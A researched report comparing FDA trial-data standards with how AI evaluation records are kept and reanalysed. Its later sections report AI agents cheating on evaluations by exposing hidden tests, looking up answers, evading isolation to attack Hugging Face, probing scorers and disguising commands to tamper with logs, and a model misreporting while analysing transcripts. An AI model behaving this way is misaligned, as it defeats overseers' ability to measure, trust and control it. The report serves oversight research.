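In 2011, reviewers most often used SAS and JMP, general statistical programs that can read almost any table, so they did not need software designed for standard data. But shared software saves them from writing the same analysis for every drug. One program, JReview, offered more than 40 automatic analyses of SDTM data. It could also open data in other layouts, but the reviewer had to do more of the setup. Part of the software's benefit therefore came from the common format, which would have saved less work without the software.

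Reviewers still had to understand the output of FDA's automatic tools. In the later survey, 85 of 114 reviewers said they modified this output before putting it in a review, and only 12 said they would use it unchanged.

### Reviewers, fees and deadlines

Congress introduced user fees in 1992, when FDA had long backlogs, according to a primer by the American Action Forum, a policy institute. In return for the fees, FDA commits to hiring plans, investment in data systems and target dates for its decisions. The usual review times of 6 or 10 months are therefore goals rather than limits set by statute. For drugs with new active ingredients, these goals come to about 8 or 12 months when the filing period is included.

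The average review time for new medicines has fallen from more than two years to less than one since 1992, according to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association. FDA could work quickly before most data were standardized. Booz Allen Hamilton found that, among priority NDAs submitted from October 2002 onward and approved at the first decision, paper applications reached approval in an average of 174 days, faster than electronic ones.

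Additional staff and firmer deadlines are more likely than data standards to explain much of the improvement. But deadlines can discourage optional work, because a reviewer who is short of time can skip a sensitivity analysis and still finish on schedule.

Reviewers also need training. Of 130 JMP users in the 2011 survey, 8 considered themselves experts and 73 lacked confidence or rarely used the program. Several years later, about a fifth of the staff surveyed were unsure whether they had ever reviewed SDTM or ADaM data. Many had taken courses, but some then waited so long for a suitable application to review that they did not use what they had learned.

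FDA has recently lost many of these people. It said that one-fifth of its review staff left in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). The Associated Press reported a similar figure for CDER and attributed the losses to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations (summarized in The Independent, *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*). In June 2026, an FDA official said the agency planned to hire about 2,200 people and had secured 600. It still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

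FDA decisions fell only slightly, from 85 in the first half of 2025 to 79 in the first half of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). Approvals of novel products rose from 19 to 26. These figures don't show how thoroughly the remaining reviewers recomputed results. Standard data may have reduced the effect of the loss of staff, since a reviewer who takes over a colleague's application already knows the layout, but FDA has published no measurement of this.

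### Did standard data save FDA time?

The best available figures come from the later FDA assessment. This table shows the average days to FDA's first decision on original applications to CDER, excluding those with major amendments, with the number of applications in parentheses.

| Type of review | Goal | With SDTM | Without SDTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, new active ingredient or biologic | 243 | 212 (46) | 232 (12) |
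| Priority, other | 183 | 160 (23) | 175 (20) |
| Standard, new active ingredient or biologic | 365 | 365 (53) | 367 (7) |
| Standard, other | 304 | 306 (127) | 295 (117) |

With SDTM, priority reviews were 15 to 20 days shorter, while standard reviews took about the same time or 11 days longer. In most standard reviews, FDA seems to have used nearly all the time it had, so the decision date is a poor measure of the work involved. Medical reviewers also finished their own reviews 17 to 21 days sooner with SDTM on priority applications, but 17 to 23 days later on standard ones.

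Sponsors chose whether to use SDTM, which makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. FDA refused to file 2 percent of original applications with SDTM data and 9 percent of those without. The standard may have prevented some refusals, but companies that adopted it early may also have been better prepared in other ways.

The pattern for approvals reversed between the two reports. In 2011, Booz Allen Hamilton found that FDA had approved 67 percent of priority NDAs with SDTM and 81 percent of those without, but warned that the SDTM group was small and that reviewers considered those applications more complicated. In the later assessment, which counted only approvals at the first decision, applications with SDTM usually did better. Approval rates are also a doubtful measure of reanalysis, because data that are easier to check may make it easier to find a reason to refuse approval.

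In the later survey, 45 of 51 primary clinical reviewers agreed that standard data reduced the time they spent preparing data, and 37 of 52 said it gave them more time for additional analyses. Reviewers may therefore have used the time saved for more thorough work, which would not lead to earlier decisions. This inference relies on reviewers' impressions, and neither report recorded how many hours they spent on a reanalysis.

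FDA has not filled the gap since. In the "Impact of Requiring Standards" section of its June 2026 assessment, FDA gives no figure for review time saved and mentions only its continuing work on standards and an earlier agency assessment that covered their impact.

### The industry's 60 percent

Industry publications report much larger savings. Applied Clinical Trials' *Saving Time and Money* (2007) reports that CDISC standards could save as much as 60 percent of the resources for a study, and 80 percent in the start-up stage. The research firm Gartner and CDISC produced the estimate with support from PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association. A Gartner executive, CDISC's president and a member of CDISC's board wrote the article.

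The percentages come from applying savings reported in interviews with 35 people at 22 companies to industry averages, without comparing similar trials with and without the standards. They also exclude the time patients spend in the trial. If BP301 took 20 months, including 12 months of treatment and visits, a 60 percent saving would apply only to the other 8 months and shorten the trial by 4.8 months, or 24 percent.

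CDISC (2014) later claimed that the standards save 70 to 90 percent of the time before the first patient enrolls, and about 75 percent of the later time that doesn't involve patients. Both estimates concern sponsors' work and assume that the company adopts the standards at the start of the study. A company may well save money by reusing its forms and programs, but the estimates don't show whether an FDA reviewer can recompute the result any faster.

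### Necessary, helpful or unproven

Reanalyzing one trial requires less than doing the same for most applications, so the conditions deserve separate ratings for each.

| Condition | For one trial | For most applications |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to patient-level data | Necessary, unless the sponsor volunteers the data | Necessary, probably as a duty to send data with every application |
| Documented derivations | Necessary for checking the sponsor's choices, helpful for trying other methods | The same |
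| Trained staff | Necessary | Necessary; user fees are a helpful way to pay for them |
| Common format | Helpful | Helpful, especially for pooling; hours saved unproven |
| Shared review software | Helpful | Helpful, if reviewers know how to use it |
| Automated checks on arrival | Unproven | Unproven |

The case for the common format is strongest for pooling trials. For single trials, the format probably reduced the work of reanalysis, but the evidence that it sped up reviews is mixed. The rating for automated checks may reflect only a lack of research. FDA could test their value by comparing how often reviewers had to ask for missing data before and after September 2021.

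## The records that AI evaluations leave today

Companies that build AI models test their own products, as drug companies do, and buyers and governments rely on the results. But AI companies don't have to follow a common data standard, so each decides what to record, how to format it, and how much to show outsiders. Researchers and government institutes have built several formats for these records, all voluntary. The best of these logs are more complete than a trial's datasets in one respect, because software can record nearly everything a model did.

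### From twelve attempts to one percentage

An AI evaluation, often called a benchmark, is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. FIX4, an invented example, tests whether a model can repair four faulty computer programs. For each task, the evaluator sends the model a prompt describing the fault. The model can use tools to open files, edit them and run the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Software called a scaffold passes the model's requests to these tools and returns the output. The attempt continues until the model submits its repair or reaches a limit on time or length. The transcript is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs in one attempt.

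A scorer then turns the attempt into a score. In FIX4 the scorer is a program that runs hidden tests on the repaired code and gives 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. For answers that no program can check, such as essays, evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge and give it a written rubric.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Evaluators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, but some of it remains even at zero, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes. FIX4 therefore gives the model three attempts at each task:

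| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 (sandbox crashed) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts, or 42 percent. Without the crashed attempt, the figure is 5 of 11, or 45 percent. If a task counts as solved after one success in three attempts, the model solved 75 percent of the tasks. Requiring two successes lowers that to 25 percent. All four figures are reasonable ways to report the result. A reader who sees only "FIX4: 75%" can't work out the others, and can't tell whether the model failed task 4 because it lacked the skill, it refused to try or the test was faulty.

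The same problem occurs with real benchmarks. LLaMA 65B has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation software. The paper also computes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for Llama-2-7B in two common ways. Dividing the model's total error by the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) gave 5.47, and dividing it by the number of words gave 8.79, though papers may call either number "perplexity."

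An outsider with access to the model can sometimes run the evaluation again, which no FDA reviewer can do with a trial. A new run tests whether the result recurs, but it produces new transcripts, perhaps from a model that the developer has since changed. The outsider still needs the original records to check the original calculation.

### The Inspect log

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, which writes a log for every run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the log's fields. Its vocabulary differs from the one above: "task" means the whole evaluation, "sample" means one attempt at one problem, and "epoch" is the attempt number. These are the main parts, with FIX4 as the example:

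| Part of the log | Contents | In FIX4 |
|---|---|---|
| eval | Evaluation and version, dataset, model, settings, sandbox type, software versions, code revision | Three attempts per task, temperature 1 |
| plan | The steps of the run | Send the prompt, then let the model use its tools |
| samples | An entry for each attempt | 12 entries |
| reductions | Repeated attempts combined into one score per task | Four scores |
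| results | Aggregate scores, numbers of attempts planned and completed | 42 percent |
| config_updates | Settings someone changed during the run | None |
| log_updates | Later edits to the log's labels and notes | "Checked by a second person" |

Each sample contains the prompt, the expected answer, the messages, the events in the run, the model's final output and the scores. If an attempt ended early, the sample also contains the error or limit that stopped it. A reader can see that the last attempt at task 3 crashed, much as the "NOT DONE" row shows that patient 1042 missed a visit. The eval section records whether the developer chose to score attempts that ended in an error, so the reader knows whether to expect 42 or 45 percent. Another field shows whether a fallback model took over from the one under test.

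Suppose someone finds that the scorer wrongly rejected the first repair of task 2 because the program printed an extra blank line. With Inspect's editing function, a reviewer can correct the score and give a reason. Here is a simplified version of the entry afterwards:

```json
{
  "id": "task-2",
  "epoch": 1,
  "scores": {
    "hidden_tests": {
      "value": 1,
      "history": [
        {"value": 0},
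        {"value": 1,
         "provenance": {
           "author": "reviewer-7",
           "reason": "Scorer rejected an extra blank line"
         }}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Inspect then recomputes the aggregate, which rises from 42 to 50 percent. The old score stays in the history, so a reader who disagrees can go back to it. A reviewer can also mark an attempt as invalid, with a name, date and reason, and leave its transcript in the log.

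This history records a change only when someone makes it with the editing functions. UK AISI's *Log Files* also shows how to load a log, change its contents directly and save it, and that procedure adds no entry to the history. The log can document honest corrections, but it offers an outsider little protection against a developer who quietly changes a score.

Recomputation may also require the developer's code. Inspect rebuilds the aggregate from the scores, but it needs that code if the evaluation defines its own way of averaging. Inspect can load and run the code automatically, though UK AISI advises doing this only with logs the reader trusts. The log gives the code's revision in Git, the usual system for tracking changes to software, and has a flag for changes not saved to Git. If that flag is set, the revision doesn't fully identify the code that ran.

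An outsider who wants to replace the scorer needs the output it scored. If that output is a written answer, the log usually contains all of it. But FIX4's hidden tests ran on files in the sandbox, and a sample has no dedicated field for the final versions of those files. Unless the developer saved them, the outsider would have to reconstruct the repaired program from the edits in the transcript.

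Developers can also switch off Inspect's detailed record of each sample. To save space, the log by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. Logs can still reach several gigabytes, so Inspect normally stores them in a compressed format about an eighth the size of plain JSON text.

UK AISI provides a viewer, functions that turn logs into tables, and a command that exports a run's settings so that others can repeat it. The institute also built Inspect Scout, a tool for reading transcripts in bulk, with the company Meridian Labs. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggested features based on its own work, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

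### Every Eval Ever

Inspect logs help only with evaluations run in Inspect. Other evaluators use Stanford University's HELM or EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness, which lay out their files differently, and many results appear only in papers or on leaderboards. Every Eval Ever is a shared format for all of these. Members of the EvalEval Coalition, a research community of more than 500 people, developed it and collected detailed comments from about 40 researchers and looser feedback from about 110.

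Each record is a JSON file on one run, with four blocks of information:

- The source block gives who reported the result and whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. It also separates results copied from a document from those that came out of a run.
- The model block has the model's name and the service or software through which the evaluator reached it, since the same model can behave differently on different services.
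- The configuration block has settings such as temperature and the number of samples.
- The results block has each score with its range, its uncertainty and whether a lower number is better. A score of 0.31 is good on some measures of toxic language and poor on a coding test.

An optional fifth block goes in a separate file, with a line for each prompt, output and score. For models that use tools, it can include the tool calls and sandbox logs.

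Converters turn HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect files into this format, and a validator checks each contribution for required fields and correct data types. Like the automated checks on trial data, it does not test whether the values are true. The validator requires few fields by design, so a contributor can add a score from an old paper that omits the temperature. Every Eval Ever accepts such a score and leaves the gap visible, whereas FDA returns a submission that lacks a basic dataset.

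This leniency helped the collection grow quickly. By 4 May 2026 it had more than 200,000 aggregate results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also measured how often the original sources had supplied each field:

| Field | Share of results with the field, averaged across formats |
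|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

These averages weight every format equally, regardless of size. If every result is weighted equally instead, the service that ran the model is missing or "unknown" for 98 percent of results. The collection is a convenience sample of published results that others chose to contribute, so the percentages may not hold for all evaluations. They also don't show what developers recorded but did not share.

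### What counts as one evaluation?

In July 2026 the format had 79 open review comments and no resolved ones, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*. Several concerned the basic question of what the field evaluation_id should identify.

One reviewer asked whether two runs of the same model with different settings should share an identifier, as they would if the identifier were built from the model's name. Another answered that every run should have its own, even an exact repetition. A third said a timestamp would make identifiers unique, but nobody had a good way to express "slightly different params" readably. Another concern was that the recorded retrieval time changes when a contributor resubmits a result or updates it for a new version of the format, which makes the copy look new.

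Suppose a developer runs FIX4 twice on one model, with 5 successes in 12 attempts at a low temperature and 7 in 12 at a high one. Contributors copy the first result from a leaderboard in June and again in July, so the collection has four records. The two runs average 50 percent, but the four records average 46 percent because the first run counts three times. An identifier based on the model and benchmark would count too few runs, because it would treat the two as one.

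Pooled analyses of drug trials go wrong in the same way if a sponsor gives one patient two identifiers. But a patient is one person however the sponsor labels the rows, so CDISC could define USUBJID by reference to the person. An evaluation has no such natural boundary, so changing the temperature, prompt or scaffold might produce a new evaluation or a variant of an old one, depending on the analyst's question. Every Eval Ever currently gives each run a random identifier, keeps all the records and leaves analysts to find duplicates.

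Reviewers raised a related problem with averages. One leaderboard records a "Mean win rate" across benchmarks in the same structure as its entries for individual benchmarks. A program that averages all the entries counts some results twice, and the format has no flag to prevent this.

### Evaluation Cards and OpenEval

The Evaluation Cards website displays records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) based the site's list of fields on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

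The site files each score under up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite of several benchmarks, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, a reader can trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported in a composite by the company Artificial Analysis. This provides part of what FDA calls traceability, but the reader can trace no further than the reported score unless someone also shared the transcripts.

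Sources may call one model "gpt-4," "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4," so the site uses a separate step to map these names to a single identifier. This makes comparison possible, but it could also hide a real difference between versions, because "gpt-4-0613" refers to a dated version and the other two names may not.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that:

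- 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the evaluation, such as the temperature or the prompt template.
- Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported comparable results, the developers had filled in none of those details and the outsiders 16.6 percent.
- The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the documentation in the cards' schema.
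- Only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

Much of this evidence overlaps with the figures from Every Eval Ever, which supplied the results, and the two projects share several researchers. A developer may also have reported the temperature in a document that nobody converted. The comparison between developers and outsiders is still informative because developers know their own settings and can easily report them.

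The site leaves missing values blank. The EvalEval Coalition states that it does not estimate scores and that it keeps results from developers and outsiders side by side instead of merging them. BP301's sponsor filled in patient 1042's missing value with an estimate, and flagged it, because the analysis required a number. A public catalog doesn't require one, so leaving the cell empty is better.

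OpenEval, a separate repository, is organized by test item. Each entry contains one item, every model's response to it, and the scores for each response. According to OpenEval, it has more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks, or roughly 36 responses per item. This layout suits researchers looking for items that are faulty or too easy.

OpenEval also describes scoring in detail. In one example, an answer to a set of homework questions scored 0.78. The entry names the judge, gpt-4o, and includes the checklist it used, with items such as whether the answer covered all the questions. An outsider could have another judge score the same response with the same checklist. OpenEval offers converters for HELM and for results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and anyone can contribute.

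### Advice from governments

CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 30 January 2026, under its old name, CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March.

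The international network's guide builds on this draft and is specific about records. The network includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and it wrote the guide for outside evaluators. It advises them to keep:

- full logs of the model under test, including inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment
- separate logs of any AI judge
- the model version, the service that ran it, the code revision and all settings
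- labels that show whether a log comes from debugging, development or the final test

The guide recommends frameworks such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, but it doesn't specify a standard file layout. It doesn't cover evaluations of tool-using models like FIX4, but notes that many of its practices apply to them. A footnote notes that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible.

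Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some records. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, warns that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the skill being tested. Some questions on weapons or hacking are dangerous in themselves. The post suggests giving the public a description of such data and sharing more with trusted bodies. Drug sponsors similarly send FDA patient records that they would not post online.

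### The nearest clinical counterparts

| Clinical record | Nearest AI record | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SDTM, data as collected | Prompts, messages, events and outputs in an Inspect log | Other frameworks use other layouts |
| ADaM, data ready for analysis | Scores and reductions in Inspect; per-item scores in Every Eval Ever and OpenEval | No separate standard for analysis data |
| Define file | Each format's schema, with the scorer's name and settings | The exact rule for a score is often only in the code |
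| Reviewer's guide | Evaluation Cards, in part | Outsiders compile the cards, so they rarely explain a developer's choices |
| Controlled terminology | The name matching in Evaluation Cards | Happens after publication |
| Protocol and analysis plan | None in these formats | A log shows the settings used, but not when the developer chose them |

An Inspect log keeps raw and derived data in one file, which holds the transcript, the score for each attempt and the final percentage. A reader can go from the 42 percent to the failed repair of task 2 without matching identifiers across datasets. But anyone who corrects a score rewrites the file that contains the evidence. BP301's sponsor, by contrast, can rebuild ADVS, its blood pressure analysis dataset, without changing the collected data in VS. Every Eval Ever splits its records into two files, one for the aggregate scores and one for both the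 outputs and the scores for individual items. OpenEval also keeps each response and its scores together.

The schemas are weaker than a define file on scoring rules, which matter most to a reviewer. From Inspect's schema, a program can extract the fact that a score has a value and a history, but not that FIX4's scorer rejects extra blank lines. A good define file would include that kind of rule.

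None of these formats has a counterpart to the trial protocol, because they all record what happened rather than what was planned. The international network considers it best practice for evaluators to agree on their methods before collecting data, but Evaluation Cards leaves such plans to separate registration systems. A reader of FIX4's log can't tell whether the developer decided to count any success in three attempts before or after seeing that this gave a score of 75 percent.

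The formats also have no equivalent of the hospital chart, which someone other than the sponsor keeps. When a developer tests its own model on its own computers, it holds every copy of the transcript, so an outsider has no second source to compare the transcript with.

The formats also lack a list of all the runs. Drug sponsors generally have to submit data from every study, but an AI developer can run FIX4 ten times with different prompts and share the log of the best run. Even if that log is complete, accurate and labeled by the developer as the final test, it doesn't record the other nine runs.

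## What outsiders have learned by reanalysing AI evaluations

Outsiders who run an AI evaluation themselves keep the transcripts, but they have to ask the developer for the records if they want to study the developer's own runs.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run.

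METR uses 228 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid skilled people to attempt most of them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the other tasks it mostly relies on experts' estimates. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of attempts at two-hour tasks, 50% at eight-hour tasks and 20% at 32-hour tasks.

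GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by METR's definition, which covers exploiting a fault in the evaluation or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task the model's submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

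Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three attempts in which it cheated. The table shows how the scoring rule changes that task's success rate, and what the same choice did to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Invented task | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
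| Leave out | 2 of 3 (67%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 5 of 6 (83%) | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

METR considered none of the three values robust. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for finding the model's limit. A drug trial loses data in the same way when the sponsor excludes everyone who quit.

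The suite also has few long tasks. METR (2026) had raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but no task takes longer than 30 hours. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours therefore comes from extending the curve far beyond the longest task, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

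METR could compare the three rules because it had a transcript and a score for every attempt, and had marked the attempts that involved cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR changes a score. With only pass/fail results, METR would probably have seen just the largest number. But the transcripts can't show whether the model could have honestly solved a task it cheated on, and any cheating that nobody noticed still counts as success.

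The evaluation was only partly independent. METR used its own tasks and ran the model itself, but OpenAI gave it access to the model and to its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works). METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

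### Fitting the curve again

Software mistakes, as well as cheating, can change a time horizon. In March, METR (2026) reanalysed its own earlier runs after finding that its software applied an extra penalty, which made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent.

The analysis also found that the formula can give a model a shorter horizon when it performs better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless ones flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve can reach 50% at a longer task length.

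METR then left out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public, which cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The results for individual tasks explained most of the drop. On four public tasks in AI research, the previous model had succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. An evaluation log can't show whether a model saw the tasks in training, because that evidence is in the training data.

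The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Allowing for this might lower the Opus 4.6 estimate by another 25 to 40 percent, though METR warns against relying on those figures. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions.

In this case METR was checking its own work, but outsiders can do similar checks without asking anyone because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. These are enough to fit a different curve, but not to judge whether METR scored a private task correctly.

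### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. For each, a model receives a description of a bug that the project's developers later fixed, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI curated the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with bad tests or vague descriptions.

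OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this review missed many faults. OpenAI ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times and picked out 138 problems that it did not consistently solve. At least six engineers independently examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems:

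- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix and so rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole set of 500. But 82 problems are 16.4 percent of that set, enough to distort comparisons between models that score around 80 percent.

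The finding depended on each problem's results across repeated runs, the error messages from failed tests, and the ability to compare the tests with the problem descriptions. In one problem, correct fixes failed with an import error because the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description did not specify.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its chain of thought from a release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. This shows that the models had learned from the material,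 but not how much it raised each model's score.

The audit was not independent, because OpenAI used runs of its own model to examine a benchmark it had curated and competed on. It had reason both to defend its earlier review and to blame the tests for its models' failures. The problems and tests are public, so anyone can check the examples OpenAI gives.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then also audited that benchmark, using models' attempts, information about each task and traces of failed runs. It found flaws in roughly 30 percent of the tasks and withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, an outside company that ranks models, had already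 dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### 21,730 attempts in public

The most open of these cases is an academic study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It tested AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The researchers ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. They published all the logs, so other researchers can check their findings without a developer's permission.

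The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or some 115,000 for each attempt. Nobody could read that much by hand, so the researchers used Docent, an AI-assisted tool, to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. They found that:

- Some agents looked up the benchmark online to find the answer instead of doing the task.
- In a customer service test, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.
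- One scaffold had leaked data to the agent. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded that scaffold's results.
- On a benchmark that told agents not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the right information.

Looking up the answer inflates a model's score, while an instruction not to guess can lower the score of a cautious model. To tell these problems apart, the researchers needed the prompts, tool calls and outputs as well as the scores.

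The logs were weaker evidence of which model had produced them. The researchers found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers may serve compressed versions under the same name. Even if a log records the name accurately, a reader may not be able to tell which model produced it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should rely on pass-or-fail scores alone. Besides misstating ability, such scores may poorly predict how useful an agent will be, and can hide dangerous actions it takes along the way. The agents that used the wrong card show why hidden actions matter to a company that wants to deploy an agent.

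### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR had not run the evaluation, so it had to work from OpenAI's records. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

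| Source | What METR had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with chains of thought | Most lacked a little of the agent's activity |
| Agents' message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Times | Approximate start and end of each run | No times for individual actions |
| Main model involved | No access | METR could not test how it behaved in similar situations |
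| OpenAI staff | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own investigation was still under way |

METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal answers. METR could infer this because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

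Because METR had the messages as a separate record, it could also check whether it had enough transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of its data, OpenAI added 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

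The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In just over 7 percent of the transcripts, METR found commands that agents had deliberately disguised as different ones. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more successful tampering. The missing times were less of a problem because METR reconstructed them approximately and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

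Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and often accepted an agent's own account of what it was doing. METR checked samples by hand but could not rule out further errors or deliberate deception.

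METR took no payment and formed its own view of the evidence. But OpenAI agreed to the investigation voluntarily and set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. The two organizations also agreed to exclude some questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it was aware that its report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future.

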